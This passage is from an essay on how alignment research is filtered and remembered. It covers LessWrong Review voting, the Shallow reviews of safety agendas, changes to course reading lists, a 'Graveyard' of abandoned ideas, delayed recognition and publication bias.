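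Success in the Review brings further attention. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced a permanent home for the winners, organised into six "books" that include AI strategy and technical AI safety. The site also began showing karma in gold for posts that were likely to win according to the prediction markets. These changes help newcomers find good work, but they also make a reader in 2026 much more likely to come across the fifty winners from 2022 than the post that came 51st.

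### Does a second look correct the first?

The Review's results do not closely follow karma, as they would if it merely repeated early enthusiasm. For the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, readers found a correlation of 0.355 between the two, or 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author. Karma and Review votes rose together up to about 150 karma, after which the relationship became unclear. One reader took this as weak evidence that popular posts attract votes simply by being popular. However, the comparison covered only posts that had passed nomination, and removing the least-liked posts tends to weaken a correlation.

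In the EA Forum's Decade Review, members scored the most valuable writing from effective altruism's first ten years from −9 to +9. As on LessWrong, only posts with a written review could reach the final vote, according to *Effective Altruism the First Decade Forum Review*. *Karma Police* compared the top 150 entries with the forum's top 371 posts by karma adjusted for the forum's growth. It reports a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings and calls this a passing grade for karma, but over half of the Decade Review entries weren't in the karma list.

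The essay's author calls the analysis "mediocre" and warns that it may contain errors. The author gave every post missing from the karma list a rank of 1,000, so the 0.47 depends heavily on whether a post made the list and much less on its rank there. The Decade Review is also an imperfect standard. Its voters couldn't read everything, it left out influential books and podcasts, and it probably undervalued posts that greatly helped a small group. The author also ran the comparison about six months after the Review, and the Review may have brought some posts more karma.

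Even so, some of the best evidence in the Review's defence is that members looking back over ten years chose many posts that weren't near the top by karma. This doesn't prove that their later judgment was better, but it shows that a later vote can recover posts that karma would leave out.

The recent LessWrong results are less encouraging about how much scrutiny posts get. In the 2024 Review, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, but only 135 cast six or more votes, compared with 161 of 408 voters the year before. Partway through the 2024 Review, *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* extended the discussion phase because the leading posts weren't getting enough thorough, critical attention. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* credits one reviewer with influencing its author's vote, and adds that few reviews did.

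Since the 2023 Review, the site has multiplied each person's votes by the power of their strong vote, so a few members' votes count for up to 14 times the minimum. People whose own posts were popular therefore have more say over which posts were good. This may matter less than it appears to, because in the second Review the site team compared votes from members with more than 1,000 karma with the wider vote and found no major differences near the top of the rankings.

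The *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* show that the process can recognise some important work and overlook other important work. First place went to *AI Control*, a paper on using AI systems safely even if they try to subvert the safeguards. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, an earlier post that one reviewer credited with introducing central ideas of that agenda, came 95th, so somebody who reads only the winners would miss an important source. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that did much to popularise sparse autoencoders, came 74th, while a guide to interior decorating came 27th. The decorating guide may well have been more useful to the average voter, and some voters may have judged the forum's short link post instead of the paper. But because the ranking mixes alignment research with posts on unrelated subjects, it is a poor guide to progress in alignment.

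Written reviews can correct a post even if its rank doesn't change. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* came 26th, and its author wrote in a review that some of its claims had turned out wrong. The "Best of LessWrong" page shows a critical review by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, beside *AI Control*. A reader who sees the criticism learns more from the Review than from a karma score.

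However, the rules discourage some of this criticism. In the comments on *Are we full of bullshit?*, one member pointed out that a critical review can help get a bad post into the final vote, so the critic does better to wait until somebody else has reviewed it favourably. Another proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that were widely loved but turned out to be false or confused. A third replied that the Review already provides this, because anyone can look for posts with high karma and poor Review results. That would work if every popular post were properly considered, but a popular post can also be missing from the results because nobody reviewed it.

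### The case for a separate alignment review

In *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), the LessWrong team said that many people in the field wanted more review of alignment research. It proposed a trial using the annual Review, in which 88 alignment posts from 2021 had received nominations. The team was reluctant to create anything more official because alignment researchers didn't yet agree on what good work looks like.

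Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom the post named as a supporter, was doubtful. He thought much alignment writing was confused or poorly argued, but expected reviewers to be no better at spotting the problems than authors were at avoiding them. He also predicted that reviewers would repeat old arguments about whether a line of research was worth pursuing and say little about the details. One commenter objected that reviewers needn't be better than authors if they make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect them to catch much.

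Timing may explain part of the disagreement. A member of the team suggested that detailed checks are most useful soon after publication, while broader judgements benefit from a two-year wait. They also thought that a proper alignment review should include more work from outside the forum. The existing Review had allowed outside submissions that year, but this was hardly advertised.

Shah said he does give researchers detailed feedback, usually on papers, but privately. He guessed that making it public would take about ten times as much work, since he would have to explain himself to strangers and hold himself to a higher standard. Some of the best-informed judgements of alignment research are therefore in private messages and documents, and can't be reflected in karma or the Review.

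## How literature reviews and course reading lists choose what to include

LessWrong's Review mixes alignment research with everything else on the site, so newcomers and donors who want an overview of alignment alone often turn to a literature review or a course. Several compilers have published their rules for what to include.

The most complete example is a series of "Shallow reviews" of technical AI safety, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each lists research agendas and, for most of them, gives a short summary, the people involved, recent papers and posts, and any critiques the reviewers found. The reviewers call their work shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025.

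### The Shallow reviews

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) indexed as many active agendas as its reviewers could find. An agenda qualified if they had heard of it and at least one person had worked on it recently. Small projects could easily qualify. For example, one entry covers Steven Byrnes's research on the brain's social instincts and estimates its staff at one person. But an agenda that no one had worked on recently couldn't qualify, even if the idea was good.

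The rule excludes a lot of work because the field changes quickly. One of the reviewers wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field, apart from some very broad topics. If that is roughly right, a list of live agendas from 2023 contains very little of what people were working on in 2018 and would be almost useless for judging that year's ideas.

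For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the team started with the previous year's list. They set aside agendas with no public output that year and put those they knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard". They then looked for new agendas, partly by scraping papers from arXiv and machine-learning conferences to find work that never appears on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. They also scraped every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 "by karma and novelty", but didn't explain how they weighed the two. The final test was "vibes", meaning whether the work seemed relevant to them.

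Sorting by karma saves reviewers a lot of reading, but it makes their selection reflect the forum's voting habits. A technical post that few voters could follow would have been included only for some other reason, such as being on the previous list or having an author the reviewers knew.

Listing agendas rather than papers or people also excludes some work. The reviewers acknowledge that they missed exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". A researcher who announces a named programme is therefore easier to include than one who writes several good but unconnected papers. The reviewers also noticed the related problem that much of the work they considered "juiciest" ended up under "miscellaneous".

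The 2025 team searched much more widely. According to *Methodology*, they collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 AI safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post about AI. They added links from other people's collections, conference pages and a year of Twitter. A language model then filtered the links for relevance and sorted them into agendas, and the reviewers went through the rest by hand.

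The review team reports including about 700 of more than 2,000 links in one place, and about 800 of more than 3,000 scraped links in another. Either way, they discarded most of what they collected, though some of it was plainly irrelevant, such as papers on sequence indexing that used the word "alignment". The 2024 review had only about 300 links. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, so most of the increase probably came from searching more thoroughly.

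The wider search gives karma a smaller role, because an Alignment Forum post with three votes enters the pool alongside one with three hundred. But it treats authors unequally. The team considered any paper by one of the 120 researchers, whatever its vocabulary, but considered a paper by an unknown academic only if it used one of the three phrases or somebody had linked to it. The team also found that automated filtering had "systematic omissions". They set the filter to discard links cautiously, but they checked by hand only the links it kept.

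The team tried to include early and half-formed ideas too, but concedes that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write a paper about. In a young field, some of the most useful work may be making a vague problem clear enough for others to study. A review with this bias will list the later papers and may miss the confused posts that made them possible.

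Researchers who are still active in the field can get omissions corrected. When the 2024 review came out without Byrnes's agenda, he pointed this out in the comments and the reviewers restored it. The next edition, by Arb Research, listed six outputs under brain-like AI safety. If Byrnes had left the field in 2023, it is much less likely that anyone would have pointed out the omission.

A list of active agendas can also make one continuing idea look like two, one abandoned and one new. The 2023 review listed Anthropic's work on externalised reasoning oversight (checking a model's written reasoning). The 2024 edition moved it to the agendas without public output. In 2025, Arb Research listed 17 outputs under "chain of thought monitoring", which has the same basic aim. A reader of only the 2024 edition could easily have concluded that the idea was fading.

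### A database search and a guide for donors

A reviewer who searches academic databases depends less on personal knowledge of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked what peer-reviewed safety research covers and whether it focuses on existential risk as much as recent debate suggests. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of scholarly work. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "deploy".

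The search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by snowball sampling, which here meant following citations outwards from 11 papers they considered highly influential. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow domain. That left 383, about 14% of the total.

A paper that nobody had cited could pass these tests, so the method is fairer to neglected work than a ranking by karma. But the paper first had to be in one of the indexes. Preprints could enter only through the snowball sample, which began with famous papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and warn that this omits central places of discussion.

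Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms and sources probably affected what they found. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including work on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction) and on agents that can change their own code. The word "robust" is common in research on noisy data, while Kirchner and colleagues found much of the theoretical work on forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad field with close ties to ordinary safety engineering. Their evidence supports this for the indexed literature, but it can't show how much of the whole field fits that description.

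At the end, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also used citation counts to choose two representative papers for each of eight kinds of risk. Many readers will remember those sixteen papers better than the other 367.

From 2016 to 2021, the pseudonymous writer Larks published annual reviews of AI safety research that also compared charities for donors. The 2023 reviewers distinguished their project from these reviews because directing donations wasn't their main aim. It makes sense for a guide for donors to concentrate on organisations that can accept donations and have published enough to assess. Research inside a profitable company, or by someone who isn't looking for money, is less relevant to a donor even if it is excellent.

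Larks's reviews are selective, but they have an advantage for studying the ideas of 2016 to 2020. Larks assessed each year's work soon after it appeared, before anyone knew which ideas would last.

### What one alignment course dropped and added

A course organiser has to be more selective than a reviewer because participants can read for only a few hours a week. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introduction to alignment, began with a curriculum compiled by Richard Ngo. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do.) The 2022 version required about two hours of preparation a week and divided the readings into core and optional.

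Some changes between 2022 and 2023 were changes in emphasis. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its training reward was correct, shared a week with badly specified rewards in 2022 and had its own week in 2023. Adversarial techniques for supervising AI systems also got their own week. The 2022 weeks called "Learning from humans" and "Threat models and types of solutions" no longer appeared as separate units.

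Agent foundations, mostly theoretical research on how powerful goal-directed systems might behave, gradually lost its place in the course. In 2022 it shared week 7 with AI governance and careers. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* lists governance as the default for week 7 in early 2023 and agent foundations as the alternative. Agent foundations was still a unit in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, but by June 2024 BlueDot Impact listed it among the areas that the course didn't cover. That list also included shard theory (the idea that many small, context-dependent influences drive an AI system's behaviour), cooperative AI, developmental interpretability and inverse reinforcement learning, among others.

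BlueDot said it cut agent foundations because an eight-week part-time course can't cover everything in a fast-moving field. It also said the course was mostly about empirical research on the kinds of AI systems then in use, which explains why theory was an obvious thing to cut. BlueDot still described the subject as "in some ways" the "basic science of alignment" and gave participants pointers for further study, and it didn't claim that agent foundations had failed.

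For the same June 2024 round, BlueDot Impact (2024) added a session on adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks), machine unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and AI control. BlueDot explained that researchers were actively pursuing robustness and unlearning, that participants were interested in both, and that control had been out of place in the governance week. The extra session also brought the course up to BlueDot's usual eight sessions. BlueDot dropped the separate introduction to machine learning because its timing confused participants, and moved the main content into week 1.

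The course and the Shallow reviews therefore give different impressions of the same agendas. The 2024 review had entries for developmental interpretability, cooperative AI and the descendants of shard theory, all of which BlueDot left out that year. In 2025, Arb Research listed ten outputs under agent foundations. Someone who treated the course as a list of the agendas still active would have wrongly concluded that several areas were inactive when people were still publishing in them.

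Participants' ratings also influence the reading list. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports an average score of 4.35 out of 5 for core resources, from 6,118 ratings. BlueDot had already removed one of the four lowest-rated items, an article on the chip maker Nvidia. Another was an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, and BlueDot had put out a call for better ones. It had looked for replacements for the other two but found nothing better that taught the same points.

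Good ratings suggest that beginners found a resource clear and useful, which is a reasonable goal for a course. But beginners can't easily judge whether it describes the most important research. Videos scored higher than other core resources, so an idea explained in a good video has an advantage over one explained only in difficult papers. BlueDot can compensate by writing its own resources on subjects it particularly wants to teach. It wrote an introduction to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check, because it couldn't find a suitable one.

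### From a list to a citation and back

Lists could produce a form of cumulative advantage. Newcomers would cite work they found through a list, and compilers would notice those citations when they made the next list. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

There is good evidence that newcomers use the lists. Arb Research says one of its purposes is to help new researchers find their way. Several comments linking to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* are from discussions where people asked for career advice, and one commenter on the review had already sent "a number of people" to the previous edition. Another, who had recently moved into technical alignment, thanked the reviewers for putting the whole field in one place and guessed that they had left out almost nothing, although the reviewers had said in the same post that their list wasn't exhaustive.

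Course participants depend on the organisers' choices even more. Jones found that each optional further resource rarely had more than 20 readers, so a paper moved off the core list probably loses most of its readers on the course. Jones adds that some people may have read these resources without marking them as read, and that those who did read them may have been the most engaged participants. If so, the optional readings may still reach a good share of the people who go on to do research.

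Newcomers plausibly go on to cite what they first read, but direct evidence is lacking. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones reports that half of the participants completed a project, so many of them moved quickly from reading to producing something. That doesn't show what they cited, or whether they would have found the same papers without the course. Comparing the later work of people who took the course before and after it dropped agent foundations could help, but the field changed so much between 2023 and 2024 that the effect of the reading list would be hard to isolate.

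Some compilers have documented using earlier attention to find material for their reviews. The 2024 reviewers used karma to choose which forum posts to examine. The 2025 team looked for critiques through LessWrong's backlinks and Google Scholar's "cited by" lists, according to *Methodology*. A critique that nobody had linked to or cited was therefore harder to find, and an agenda could appear to have fewer problems than it had. These accounts don't show how many entries were included because of earlier attention.

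One list can also influence the next without citations. The 2024 review started from the 2023 list, and the 2025 team drew on the 2024 list when they drafted their categories. Reusing earlier lists saves work and helps reviewers keep track of small agendas, but it gives agendas already listed an advantage over those the reviewers haven't found yet.

New ideas that attract researchers can still be included without having appeared on an earlier list. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally, was a new agenda in the 2025 review and already had 17 outputs. BlueDot added robustness and unlearning partly because researchers were actively working on them. An old idea that has been dropped and has no recent output is much less likely to be added again.

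### Maps and histories

Compilers can reply that they are writing for people who need to decide what to do next. A newcomer needs colleagues and supervisors, and a funder can't support a team that has disbanded. The 2023 reviewers argued that nobody can improve how the field uses its resources without knowing how it uses them now. Adding every idea since 2016 would make a review less useful to these readers, and Arb Research already describes the 2025 edition as too long to read. On this view, the mistake is using a review as a history of the field.

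This is a good defence of the lists as guides to current work, but a weaker one when a funder receives a proposal that resembles something from 2018. The funder would want to know whether anyone had tried the idea and why they stopped, which a list of current work can't show. The reviewers recognised this need from the start, complaining in 2023 that the field had almost no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why".

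The 2024 and 2025 editions of the review separate agendas known to be inactive from those that are active but published nothing that year. In 2025 the team contacted people from most of the agendas in these two groups to ask about work it might have missed. In *Methodology*, the team warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is "not strong negative evidence about their relevance". The 2024 reviewers also cautioned that activity isn't the same as progress. However, they explained how they chose the entries only at the bottom of a very long post. Their Graveyard mostly lists names without reasons, so readers usually can't tell whether the work stopped because the idea failed.

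## What happens to alignment ideas that are abandoned

The Shallow reviewers described the contents of their first Graveyard as "ideas which seem to be dead". An idea can look dead for at least five reasons, and most of them are weak evidence of whether it was any good.

Sometimes people stop working on an idea. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed "market making", in which one AI system predicts what a person will eventually believe and another looks for the information that would change that prediction most. Market making was in the Graveyard by 2023, and two years later it still had no entry of its own among the live agendas. In other cases the work continues under a new name, as the reviewers thought had happened with AI debate. An idea can also become so ordinary that people no longer treat it as a proposal. "Oracle AI", meaning a system that only answers questions,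 was once a specialist topic in alignment and is now a fair description of a basic chatbot. Some research is never made public, including much of what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, did after 2018. Abandoned ideas can also come back. A family of proposals for AI systems that don't maximise anything has done so on a small scale.

### The 2023 Graveyard, two years on

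The Graveyard, which lists abandoned ideas, is in *Appendices to the live agendas*, a post the reviewers split off to shorten their main one. Anyone who read only the main post would have missed it. A commenter objected that splitting an index makes it harder to use, and one of the reviewers agreed.

The reviewers listed 17 abandoned ideas but doubted many of the entries. Thirteen have a question mark, a new name, a pointer to related work or a note that something similar is still alive. "Ambitious value learning?" and "Redwood interp?" are typical. Only market making, logical inductors, quantilizers and the automation of semantic interpretability have no such comment.

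Several of the ideas need a short introduction:

- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Iterated amplification starts from the observation that a person with AI assistants can answer harder questions than a person alone. Developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, make it the person's next assistant, and repeat.
- HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about where that process might end. A person answers a question by putting smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn.
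- A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might ordinarily take, instead of searching for the single best action.
- Provably beneficial AI is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's programme for machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from their behaviour.
- Automated semantic interpretability uses AI to suggest what the parts of a neural network represent.

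The table tracks these six through *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Entries are matched by subject, some more loosely than others.

| Idea | 2023 Graveyard | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | "Now called" critiques and externalised reasoning oversight | Papers under several entries on oversight | Own entry, 6 outputs |
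| Iterated amplification | Continued as critiques and recursive reward modelling | Recursive reward modelling "supposedly not dead" | No entry of its own |
| HCH | Pointer to QACI, a related proposal | QACI has an entry with 1 output | No entry for HCH or QACI |
| Quantilizers | No comment | Entry on AI that settles for "good enough", 3 outputs | Mild optimisation, 4 outputs |
| Provably beneficial AI | Pointers to two related efforts | Entries on assistance games and guaranteed safe AI | 5 outputs for each |
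| Automated semantic interpretability | No comment | Entry on AI tools that explain AI | AI explanations of AIs, 5 outputs |

Counting all six as failures in 2023 would have been wrong for at least debate and provably beneficial AI. The 2024 reviewers summarised the assistance games agenda as an attempt to turn AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", which is very close to the name listed in the Graveyard a year earlier.

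The entry on automated interpretability may have been wrong from the start. In May 2023, about six months before the Graveyard appeared, OpenAI published a method that used GPT-4 to generate explanations for individual neurons in an older model. The reviewers may have had a narrower project in mind, but they didn't name one.

It is also doubtful that debate's supposed new names refer to the same method. In externalised reasoning oversight, a supervisor reads one model's written reasoning, and no opponent is needed to challenge it. Both methods aim to help people supervise capable systems, but a researcher could easily believe in one and reject the other. By 2025 debate was again listed under its old name, with six papers in its entry. Arb Research also listed at least five papers with "debate" in the title under a broader heading, although some may be among those six.

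An abandoned idea can be hard to trace even when its new name is known. In an appendix, the 2023 reviewers wrote that impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires, had become "power aversion". They also described power aversion there as a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and added "Present state of research unknown". Iterated amplification is similar. In 2024 the reviewers expected OpenAI to build recursive reward modelling, in which AI helps people to evaluate other AI, and they connected it with the company's Superalignment team. A year later Arb Research found "No named successor to Superalignment". OpenAI may still use the method internally, but little public trace of it remains.

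A proposal can also be listed as abandoned while part of it is listed elsewhere. The Graveyard includes Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal to practise alignment on models that already beat most people at some narrow task, with the comment "lives on as scalable oversight?" The proposal introduced "sandwiching", an experiment in which non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of a model and experts then check the result. *Appendices to the live agendas* lists sandwiching separately, under miscellaneous topics.

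Logical inductors raise a different problem, since work on them may have stopped because it was finished. In 2016 MIRI researchers proved that an algorithm can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. They treated the probabilities as market prices and showed that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits against them without risking unlimited losses. The 2025 review had no separate entry for logical inductors, but it covered agent foundations, the broader field in which researchers might use them. It is hard to tell from a list of active agendas whether a missing project failed or was completed.

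Arb Research listed the science of evals (the study of how to test AI systems well) in its 2025 Graveyard, with the qualifier "but see". The same edition gave evals a top-level section because they had grown so much. The Graveyard also lists half of FAIR, Meta's long-running AI research laboratory, "including JEPA", a type of AI model that learns to predict abstract features of an image or video instead of every pixel. JEPA's leading advocate, Yann LeCun, left Meta to pursue related work at a new company, so the entry marks the end of a group's work at one employer, while the idea continued elsewhere.

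The output counts in the table are only a rough guide to activity. A paper can appear under more than one agenda, and a large paper counts the same as a short post. There are also mistakes. Someone from the company AE Studio pointed out that all three outputs listed for its agenda had invented titles, although the links led to real work, and that one critique didn't exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. Most of these entries have only four to six outputs, so one or two errors would matter.

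### When an idea becomes common knowledge

An idea may lose citations because it has succeeded. Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where a finding becomes so familiar that people use it without citing, or even knowing, its source. Few economists who write "Nash equilibrium" cite John Nash's original papers, although the term includes his name. When a term has no name attached, later readers have little to lead them back to its originator.

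The 2024 reviewers summarised mild optimisation as an attempt to "avoid Goodharting by getting AI to satisfice rather than maximise". "Goodharting" is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. "Satisfice" comes from Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s to mean choosing an option that is good enough. The summary is clear without a reference to either man, and most authors would write it the same way, so a citation count for Goodhart or Simon would not include this use of their ideas.

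It is harder to show that a particular alignment idea has been absorbed. The 2023 reviewers wrote that oracle AI was "not dead so much as ~everything LLM falls under its purview", and said much the same of tool AI, meaning systems that people use as instruments and that don't pursue their own goals. Language models fit the old description of an oracle well, but they grew out of research on predicting text, and their developers would probably have built systems that answer questions even if nobody had written about oracles. The description has also become less accurate, because some systems can now operate a computer by themselves as well as answer questions. The 2024 reviewers noted that "agency" had arrived in October of that year.

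Quantilizers have an even closer counterpart in ordinary practice. Jessica Taylor introduced them in 2016, in *Quantilizers*, as a way to limit the damage if an AI system has the wrong goal. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that a person would take action *a* in some situation. A quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they seem to serve the goal, keeps the best share *q*, and picks from these in proportion to their original probabilities. It therefore takes any action with probability at most *p*(*a*)/*q*. If a person's ordinary behaviour would cause an average harm of *C*, the quantilizer's average harm is at most

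*C*/*q*.

With *q* at 1%, the system is at most 100 times as harmful as ordinary behaviour, however badly someone specified its goal. This bound is reassuring only if ordinary behaviour is very safe.

Developers of language models often use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and a second model scores them and keeps the best. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n* samples, so its chance of being chosen is at most *n* times its probability in a single sample. The average harm is then at most *nC*, the same guarantee as a quantilizer with *q* equal to 1/*n*.

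Engineers who generate several candidates and choose the best may have found the method independently, even though it resembles quantilizers, an abandoned safety proposal. The method is an obvious thing to try, and it was used in language processing before anyone connected it with quantilizers. It is a case of obliteration by incorporation only if later users got the idea from the quantilizer proposal, directly or through others. The finished methods look the same either way, so finding out would take old emails, design documents or interviews.

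### When an idea comes back

Some papers attract little notice for years and then a great deal. Citation researchers call this "delayed recognition" and call the papers "sleeping beauties." Earlier studies required cutoffs for how long a paper had to go with little notice and how many citations then counted as recognition, and many concluded that such papers were rare.

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara, Radicchi and Flammini (2015) avoided these cut-offs with a measure called the beauty coefficient. Take a paper's citations in the year of publication, *c*₀, and in its best year, *c*ₘ, which comes *t*ₘ years later. Draw a straight line between the two on a graph. For every year *t* up to the peak, find how far the actual citations, *c*ₜ, fall below the line, and divide by the citations that year, or by one if there were none. The coefficient *B* is the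 sum:

*B* = Σ [*c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀) × *t*/*t*ₘ − *c*ₜ] / max(1, *c*ₜ).

Suppose a paper gets no citations from year 0 to year 9 and then 50 in year 10. The line rises by five citations a year, so the gaps are 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45, which add up to a *B* of 225. *B* is zero for a paper whose citations climb steadily to 50 and for one that peaks in its first year.

Ke and colleagues applied the measure to 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. They found a continuous range of delays, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, and concluded that long delays aren't exceptional. Many of the most striking cases became important in a different discipline from the one they first appeared in. The 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete is among the highest scorers. Its citations rose sharply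 from the 1990s, as quantum information grew into a field.

The coefficient *B* is of limited use for judging recent work, because a paper can't score high until its citations rise. If a 2018 alignment paper has no citations yet and becomes important in 2030, its *B* in 2026 is zero, the same as for a paper that nobody will ever need. The coefficient can show how often older papers were recognized late, but it can't identify which neglected papers from 2018 are worth revisiting. It also requires dated citations, which are hard to collect for forum posts.

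Debate shows why an alignment idea might have to wait until AI systems are capable enough to test it properly. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), no AI system could hold a serious argument in words, so they tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two AI debaters took turns choosing them, each trying to support a different answer. This was encouraging, but it didn't show that debate could settle a disputed question about medicine or computer code.

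Later tests on people seemed to count against debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave readers short written arguments for two competing answers to difficult questions about a passage, and reported the result in their title, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The 2024 reviewers listed "it doesn't work right now (2022)" as a critique of an agenda that covered debate. Someone listing abandoned ideas in 2023 could reasonably have included debate.

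Debate was proposed in 2018, but it couldn't be tested fairly until language models became better debaters, however carefully people read the proposal in 2019. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, had models argue about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. Accuracy for language model judges rose from 48% to 76%. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which would be harder to arrange for many real questions, so these results don't prove that debate can control very capable systems.

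Mild optimisation has had a weaker revival. Both later reviews list a few outputs, and in 2024 the reviewers named three researchers, including Taylor, but could not estimate the number of full-time staff or the funding. Much of the new work concerns "aspirations", where a system tries to bring a result within an acceptable range. Like quantilizers, this approach is meant to avoid extremes, but it does not use Taylor's method. Whether quantilizers have come back therefore depends on how broadly one defines the idea. So few people are involved that one researcher changing jobs could return the idea to the Graveyard.

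The 2024 reviewers suspected that factored cognition had also returned. This is the hypothesis behind HCH and iterated amplification that people can break hard questions into small pieces and solve them separately. OpenAI's o1 model worked through problems in a long series of written steps, and the reviewers asked whether this was "the revenge of factored cognition". The resemblance is partial, because amplification was meant to let a person check the small pieces, whereas o1's developers trained it mainly to get right answers, and its reasoning is often too long for a person to check every step.

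### Work that never appears

Even an excellent Graveyard can include only ideas that somebody has heard of. Arb Research used only public information and warned that its picture was therefore "off by some additional unknown factor". Estimating how much is missing requires a list of the projects people started, including those that produced no paper.

Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. It keeps a record of every study, published or not. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used this record to follow 221 studies in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*. They sorted the studies by how well the results supported the original hypotheses, then checked publications and asked the researchers to find out what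 had happened to each.

About six in ten studies with strong results were published, compared with about two in ten with null results, where the experiment found no clear effect. Researchers never wrote up nearly two-thirds of the null results, compared with about 4% of the strong ones, so most of the loss happened before any journal could reject a paper. Several researchers said they had given up because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, even when they found it interesting.

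All of these experiments had passed peer review before they began, so poor quality probably doesn't explain the difference. The figures may not carry over to alignment, however. Many alignment researchers post on forums, where they can describe a failed project in an afternoon without an editor's approval. This should make negative results easier to publish than in social science. But researchers who have run out of funding or taken another job have little reason to write up a failed project, and nobody has a complete list of alignment projects from which to measure how many go unreported.

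Some alignment research is deliberately kept private. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. One worry was that its discoveries could help others build dangerous AI sooner. Soares also wanted researchers to be free to think without first deciding whether each idea was safe to share. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work, including Scott Garrabrant's on the mathematics of agents.

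At the end of 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017 and said that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. This was unusually frank, but it didn't show outsiders what the researchers had tried, where it went wrong, or whether another team might do better. In 2023 the Shallow reviewers listed "MIRI youngbloods (see Hebbar)" in their Graveyard, which identifies some people but doesn't describe their research idea. A year later the reviewers described MIRI as "a policy org now".

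Secrecy may have been the right choice if MIRI's worry was correct, since publishing a dangerous result would be risky even if it helped historians. But the policy also covered failures, and publishing some of those could probably have saved other people time at little risk, though nobody outside MIRI can say how many.

Published papers can leave out failures too. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. But nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, which suggests their authors weren't hiding every weakness.

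Ten papers are too few to say much about the field. The 95% confidence interval for complete reporting runs from 1.8% to 40.4%, so the practice could be very rare or fairly common. Navaie did the coding alone and describes the exercise as a pilot for a larger study with two coders and at least 30 papers.

Navaie separately scored eight influential papers, published from 2017 to 2023, against eight principles, giving each paper zero, one or two points per principle. All four groups of papers averaged zero for full reporting, the principle that covers null results and failures. This is weak evidence that the papers left out null results, because the same principle also covers conflicts of interest and procedures for correcting errors, and the rules required the lower score whenever the evidence was unclear. A second person scored only three of the papers. More importantly, Navaie chose papers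 that had become influential, so the scores can show how authors report successful projects but not what happened to projects that ended without a paper.

### A retreat that everyone could see

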